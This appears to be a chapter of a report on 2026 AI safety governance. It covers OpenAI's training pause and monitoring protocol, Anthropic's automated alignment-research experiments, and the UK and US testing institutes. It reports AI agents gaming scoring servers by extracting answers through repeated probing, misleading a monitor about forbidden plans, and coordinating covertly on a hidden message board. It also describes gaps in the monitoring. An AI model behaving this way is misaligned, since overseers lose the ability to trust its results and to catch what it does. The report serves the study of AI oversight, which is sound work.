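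Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI's other research and its work on customer products continued during the pause. She also reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development in response to safety concerns.

### What changed in training

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and applied its alignment methods at more stages of training. It said it was improving its reward models to better detect unsafe behaviour and training models to report their actions more honestly. It also began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which extended its policy beyond the dangerous capabilities the framework focused on. It did not publish a standard for how much evidence was needed to start the largest training run, so outsiders could not check whether a decision to go ahead was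 justified.

The most detailed change was to monitoring:

1. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity.
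4. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. They also cover all other tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

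OpenAI had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. According to Forlini, the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a messaging board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. The new system might well have caught this, but an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is long enough for an AI agent to do a lot. Part of the monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect its aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

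### How much influence did safety staff have?

The 30-minute rule gives safety staff an advantage in an emergency because they don't have to convince a research manager that the danger is real. The activity should stop unless someone can show that the alarm is false. However, the research team takes part in the decision, and OpenAI has not explained what happens if the teams disagree or who can restart a run. The rule covers security breaches but not slower problems, such as signs that training is making a model deceptive.

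It is harder to judge how much influence safety staff had over the August pause itself. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. But OpenAI has not said publicly who decided on the pause. Pachocki, who leads the company's research, presented it to the press.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. OpenAI acted after a public break-in and a test result that triggered a written rule, whereas Anthropic had discarded part of Mythos Preview's training because of something its own staff noticed. If the New York Times was right that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-in, safety staff's arguments alone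 had not been enough to make OpenAI act. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt important training but weak evidence that its safety staff can make it do so.

Pachocki continued to argue for caution after the pause. In September he said AI labs might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). His position gives him more power over training than any safety team has, but he also has to deliver new models.

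### Dedicated teams and the distributed model

Chen said the July merger was a response to increased demands on safety staff, because OpenAI was training models much more often and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He also wanted the merger to give those staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a good argument for integration, since a separate team that receives a finished model may have only a few days to test it. The Next Web added that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and not acted on, and that many security organisations have spread out their specialists for similar reasons.

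Critics of the merger worried about independence, because a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports directly to the company's leadership. The newsletter aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that this structure mattered more than the number of departures. If Jain's staff think a run is unsafe and the researchers disagree, the dispute goes to Glaese and then to Chen, whose division is trying to complete the run. The faster schedule Chen described is a reason to involve safety staff early, but it also makes it more important that someone who isn't working to that schedule can object.

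The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Integration helps make a model safer during training, but independence matters more for judging whether the model is safe enough to continue. A developer could put most of its safety researchers in the training teams and keep a small group of reviewers who report directly to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could support such a group, but it needs information that doesn't come only through managers responsible for launching models.

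OpenAI's history doesn't show which way of organising safety work is better. Superalignment was a dedicated team, and managers still refused it compute. While Safety Systems still had its own head, the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in went unnoticed for months. The August pause came after the merger, but so soon afterwards that the new structure is unlikely to be the reason for it.

Better evidence would first show who can stop a training run. OpenAI could publish how often its alerts led to a pause, how long each pause lasted and who allowed the work to resume. The most revealing cases would be those where safety staff stopped a run that research managers wanted to continue. If there were none over several years of rapid training, that would suggest that either the two groups almost always agreed or the safety staff had little power. An outside evaluator would need to interview staff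 to tell which.

If safety staff could send written objections to the board's committee, and an outside evaluator could read them, a later investigation could compare the warnings with what happened. Without such a record, a distributed organisation can easily lose track of its own commitments. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

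Although staff retention is easier to count, it is harder to interpret. No 2026 figure has been published to compare with the estimate Kokotajlo gave Fortune in 2024 of how many AGI safety staff remained. Departures of well-known leaders are a poor substitute because executives leave for many reasons. Comparing how many safety researchers and other researchers leave each year would be more useful, as would asking those who leave whether managers had acted on their concerns.

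David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why publicly. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI labs should operate with the care of nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he saw the main problem as the company's culture, not a missing rule, and said its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, mostly before the merger, so his criticism applies to the older structure at least as much as to the new one.

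## Alignment research done by AI agents, 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to automate alignment research in 2023, but GPT-4 was little help. By 2026 AI agents could run whole experiments, and researchers at Anthropic returned to the idea. Two of them, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. In April 2026 they and three colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to a group of Claude agents.

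Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They wanted to give the well-defined problems to AI so that people could spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones.

### The April experiment

As in 2023, a small model taught a larger one. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion weights, taught Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Anyone can download both models, and each training run took less than two hours. The larger model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task much like the reward-modelling one on which OpenAI had got its worst results.

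The researchers chose this problem partly because a computer can score it. The score was again performance gap recovered (PGR), with 1 as the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and stored their code where the other agents could copy it. They could not see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score.

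The agents' best method scored 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. The experiment cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks from these numbers. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they also spent only about a seventh as many hours on the problem as the agents did. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions, which tends to inflate the best score.

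The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, to keep the agents from all trying the same thing. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but made much less progress than agents given suggestions. More detailed guidance hurt their performance. Agents given a fixed workflow went straight to full experiments instead of trying their ideas in small tests first, as the other agents did.

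### How one of the methods works

One of the methods the agents found, called EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others:

1. Before any training, ask the student which answer is better. Use several wordings and swap the order of the answers, to see whether its opinion is stable.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question, using the teacher's confidence, the student's opinion and how often the two agree. This step uses no correct answers.
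3. Combine the two opinions into a corrected label, giving the teacher more weight where it seems reliable.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels.
5. Use the trained student's better opinions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, then correct the labels and retrain. Do this twice.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.7 that answer A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such questions, the corrected probability for A is

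(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.61, and the student keeps its own opinion.

The method works only if the untrained student already has useful opinions. That weakness became important when Anthropic tried it on a larger model.

### Uneven transfer

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods for chat data to two new tasks, checking answers to maths problems and checking computer code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to redesign the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but did harm on coding, where it relied on the student's own predictions, which were much weaker. The strong maths result makes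 it unlikely that the best method succeeded on chat data by luck alone.

The researchers then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The model's initial preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had used only the simplest way of asking for those preferences and suspect a better one might have worked.

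The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* mentioned this failure in its headline, which said the results had "vanished in production". The headline fairly describes the one method Anthropic tested in production. Anthropic's public summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, and at least two other methods scored above 0.9. Nobody has reported whether those others would work on a production model.

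### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models made more mistakes.
- Some tried many random starting points for training and kept the luckiest result, then used that model to train the next.
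- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. They saved this trick for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours. Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data passed the separate tests meant to catch such shortcuts, so the main experiment used only the chat data. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but after so many unpredicted tricks it is hard to be sure that it found them all.

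### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) addressed faults that chatbots actually have, rather than this artificial problem. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to retrain small open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on each fault. Five others then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so that it could not change its account after seeing the result. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model.

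For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that makes no improvement on one test scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly lenient, since the knowledge test had only 300 questions and a model could lose several percentage points and still pass.

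The table shows the best results from the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
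| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
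| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and most held up in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long, difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced. But the larger models were far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

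Cheating appeared rarer. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans as it reasons. That tendency may not last, as Pachocki warned in September that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their own chain of thought (Fortune, 2026).

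### The comparison with experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

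The rules strongly favoured the agents. They could see their scores and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human researchers submitted an idea without testing it. Under the scoring rule, an idea that improved the results on all but one of the tests scored zero, and a person could not find and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

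On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas. It also reported that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing between methods, who would use the best one.

In a further test, the researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so experts' initial ideas added little once agents could search for themselves. But the agents depended on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. In a single trial, removing the survey of published research reduced the share of the gap they closed from about 29% to 21%.

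### A weaker model helps to align a stronger one

The last part of the August study came closest to Superalignment's plan to have each AI system help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could write training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

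The result is promising, but the two models were almost equally capable. On an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the student is far more capable. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve its score in the same tool that the researchers used for the final comparison.

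Anthropic's summary describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. This claim does not appear in the technical report, which compares the solution's data use only with that of published training methods for other models. Anthropic's full procedure must also address many problems beyond the ten that Sonnet 5 worked on, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much work agents could save.

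### Mistakes that reviewers would miss

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had set out the main objection in May. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, is a co-author.

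They distinguish tasks with a clear measure of success from "fuzzy" tasks, where experts may disagree about the right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment has many of these, because nobody can safely test directly whether a powerful model would cause a disaster if it had the chance. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger.

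Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this harder in several ways. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers would not think to look for. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

Shared blind spots are dangerous when people combine many studies into one judgement. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of missing a deceptive model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is less than one in a thousand. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all would miss the model if it were wrong, the chance is at least 10%. Even if each study were careful and honestly reported, people who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

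Neither Anthropic experiment answers this objection. Both used problems whose solutions could be scored, and Chen and colleagues say they chose theirs partly to avoid open-ended human judgement. The April researchers found that checking the agents' ideas took much less time than coming up with ideas themselves, which supports the claim in OpenAI's 2022 plan that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But they expect this difference to shrink if agents learn only from scores and their methods become harder to understand. They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

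### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is trying to automate AI research in general. In October 2025 Altman set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had met its first target, an AI research intern. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

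By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

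*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These are OpenAI's own measurements. "Intern" seems about the right word for these agents, and a system that can choose and manage whole projects would be a large step beyond them.

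An automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, as OpenAI argues, but the company's figures do not show how much of the agents' work was on alignment. The company also says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and stays aligned.

Cheaper research labour will help alignment only if managers give alignment work enough compute, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get. In August, OpenAI quickly shifted compute to other uses after it restricted work with Astra. Over the following week, the compute assigned to models of that class fell by 59%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

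### What experts are still needed for

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports this, since the agents' results depended on the researchers' choice of tests and not on the experts' ideas. When agents worked to raise a score on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Designing a good evaluation is hard. The April researchers knew the weak-to-strong problem well and worked hard to prevent cheating, but they did not foresee what the agents would do. People who can design good evaluations will probably become more valuable, because one good evaluation can now guide hundreds of experiments. Junior researchers may have a harder time, because many of them learn to judge research by trying out methods, and agents now do that work for about $4 an hour in model use, compared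 with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people.

Agents may take over some evaluation design too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure designed by an agent would affect all the research that relied on it. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of evaluations long after agents run most experiments.

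Outside overseers need the same experts. People can design evaluations without working at a frontier developer, and the August study relied on public tests from many research groups. But a public test becomes less useful as an independent check once agents train models to do well on it, so overseers also need tests that developers have not seen. Developers are better placed to know what to test for, because new failures often appear first in their unreleased models.

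### Cheaper for outsiders, but easier for insiders

Automation has made some alignment research cheap. OpenAI's smallest 2023 Superalignment grant, $100,000, would pay for the April experiment five times over. Running five of the August study's agents for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 in model use, plus the cost of the chips. A university group could afford that, and one of the study's three authors was at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic released the code and data from the April study and the agent system from the August one, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models.

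Developers can spend far more. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November some were using up to $23,000 a day, more than the entire April experiment had cost. Developers can also run agents on their unreleased models.

The difference may grow as the research gets harder. Agents were able to try hundreds of ideas in August because each needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each fix could take many long, expensive runs.

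Outside researchers cannot run the most important experiments, however much funding they have. Only Anthropic could test EM Posterior in its production training or give Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to work on. The April study shows how fragile a result from small models can be without such tests. On balance, automation makes it easier for outsiders to develop alignment methods, but it gives a greater advantage to the companies that can try them on frontier models.

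Developers could reduce this advantage without giving away their models. Sonnet 5's solution was a small set of training examples, which an outside group could easily have written. A developer could accept such examples, train an early version of a model on them and return the scores, much as the server did for the agents in April. Outsiders would need many attempts, since Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. They would also have to trust the developer to report the scores honestly.

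## Government institutes and independent evaluators, 2023 to 2026

People outside an AI developer need to be able to check the scores it reports. Britain and the United States each set up a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and several nonprofits do similar work. All of these organizations need staff who understand how frontier models are trained, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

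### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK institute, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to the DSIT annual report for 2025 to 2026, AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI receives around $80 million.

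AISI has recruited senior people from the labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described AISI as a model for other countries. Its reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had written for that purpose.

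The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by government standards. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, the salary is a £74,605 base plus a £70,395 "technical allowance", so AISI has to nearly double the base to compete for these people. It also pays about £21,600 a year into the pension. The total is still far below what Anthropic reportedly offers mid-level engineers.

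To make up for lower pay, AISI offers access to several frontier models before their release, plenty of compute, and freedom from "product pressure". It can hire people of any nationality, but the advertised job requires a security clearance, and candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. That rules out many researchers in California, where much of the field is based.

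Irving has worked both at a frontier company and at a government institute. When he left DeepMind at the end of 2023, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy instead, because he thought the research he cared about needed a developer's models and compute. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the strongest models. But he came to believe that people at the labs mistake this work for the important part of the research. He blames the labs' natural advantages, their culture and "a dose of groupthink" for keeping their safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

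AISI's work on AI control shows that an outside group can study defences before companies build them. When the institute began, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers simulated them. One team designed safeguards against a misbehaving model, and another tried to defeat them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind, though he does not say that AISI's research caused this.

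The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds alignment research outside the institute, and puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. Most of this support goes through the Alignment Project, a fund it started in July 2025 that offers academics and nonprofits grants and computing power. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the fund's first partners, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in early 2026. The companies' contributions support researchers they do not employ, and AISI's involvement partly separates the donors from the recipients. If the fund came to depend on the companies, that would be a bigger concern, because a cut in their contributions would hurt the researchers best placed to criticise them.

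The institute has a closer relationship with developers than a regulator usually has. It tests their models by agreement, works with them on fixes and has signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) stressed that its researchers avoid the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their pay is free of those conflicts, but a company that disliked AISI's findings could narrow its next agreement, and much of AISI's best work depends on those agreements.

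AISI has also moved closer to the security services. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Intelligence experience should help with assessing the risks of cyberattacks and weapons, but is less obviously useful for judging whether a model has hidden aims. AISI still relies on people with a background like Irving's for that.

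In 2026 Irving decided to leave AISI for family reasons, return to the San Francisco Bay Area and found a nonprofit for alignment research. He will keep advising AISI. The institute is losing one of its most experienced people, but his departure adds to the supply of experts outside the labs.

### The American institute and its changing mandate

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. VentureBeat had reported a month earlier that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Christiano thus met with suspicion there before Burns, another alignment expert, did. In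 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release.

After Donald Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) covered reports that job cuts at NIST would affect the institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and greatly harm national security. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Tech Policy Press reported. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still test models for security risks but was also supposed to help American AI companies.

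Developers take part by choice. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a later executive order asks them to submit new models for voluntary review. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is also very small compared with what it has to test. It would pay for about 435 days of AI use at the rate of OpenAI's heaviest individual users in November 2026.

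In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or close the centre, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### Collin Burns's four days

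Collin Burns seemed an unusually good choice to run CAISI because he had worked at two of the three leading American developers, and few people could have been better at judging whether a company's account of a training run made sense. At OpenAI, he was lead author on the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, according to MeriTalk.

He began on Monday 20 April 2026. By Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic and that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected.

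The Commerce Department described it differently. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". The two accounts differ on whether he had started and who made the decision. Neither suggests that he had done anything wrong or was incapable of doing the job.

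Anthropic, the new director's former employer, was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the models that most needed testing, and CAISI had to assess the security risks of such models.

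Anthropic's links to government had already drawn criticism. Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior Biden adviser had brought in staff who later supported policies Anthropic favoured. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some people called these ties a conflict of interest.

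There were legitimate reasons to worry about Burns too. He would have been judging the work of recent colleagues, and he might have wanted to return to the company one day. But governments have ordinary ways of handling such conflicts. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception. A deputy could have handled Anthropic's models. This would have been awkward because Anthropic was so important to the centre's work, but Burns could still have applied his experience to models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers.

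Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He thought the administration had removed Burns just because of his ties to the company, and called it "a dumb but predictable own goal". If Ball is right about the stock, Burns had already resolved his most obvious financial conflict of interest.

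The case probably harmed recruitment more than it harmed any single evaluation. Lab researchers who consider a government job already expect to lose money. After April 2026, they also had to consider that they might give up shares and move house, only to be dismissed within a week because of a dispute between the government and their former employer. Researchers from companies on better terms with the White House might worry less, but that would give the government a reason to choose experts by their employer's standing.

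### Fall's resignation and the end of publication

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a scientist and administrator who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also held posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. MeriTalk mentions no job at an AI developer. Fall understood government far better than Burns and was unlikely to be accused of loyalty to Anthropic.

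In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* portrays Lutnick as the leading figure in this confrontation, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

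In this case, CAISI's technical judgement could affect a major decision, but the public learned of that judgement from the company the centre had tested. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations.

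The Office of Senator Budd (2026) connects those reports with a 2 June executive order. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

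Budd supported a role for the security agencies but argued that by publishing its work, CAISI helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe models. CAISI had released an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as recently as 1 May, and an earlier evaluation had found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The government could have kept dangerous details secret while still publishing its general conclusions.

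Fall resigned in July after about three months. According to *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head. Raman had been confirmed as NIST's director only that month, after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Commerce Department thought a permanent director could be named within weeks, but there was still none in November.

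By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job.

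A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Officials who work close to the president may get a faster hearing, and some observers hoped they would also get more money. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which would make such interference hard for outsiders to detect.

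OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may have been trying to win favour with an overseer, or it may have preferred one competent tester to several confused ones. We can't tell which from the request alone.

Burns and Fall had very different backgrounds and neither lasted in the job, so the centre's problem goes beyond choosing between a director with lab experience and one independent of the labs. Either kind of director needs secure funding, some protection from dismissal and permission to report what the staff find.

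### METR, Apollo Research and academic groups

Nonprofit evaluators must raise money and persuade companies to give them access, though they don't have to worry about a change of president.

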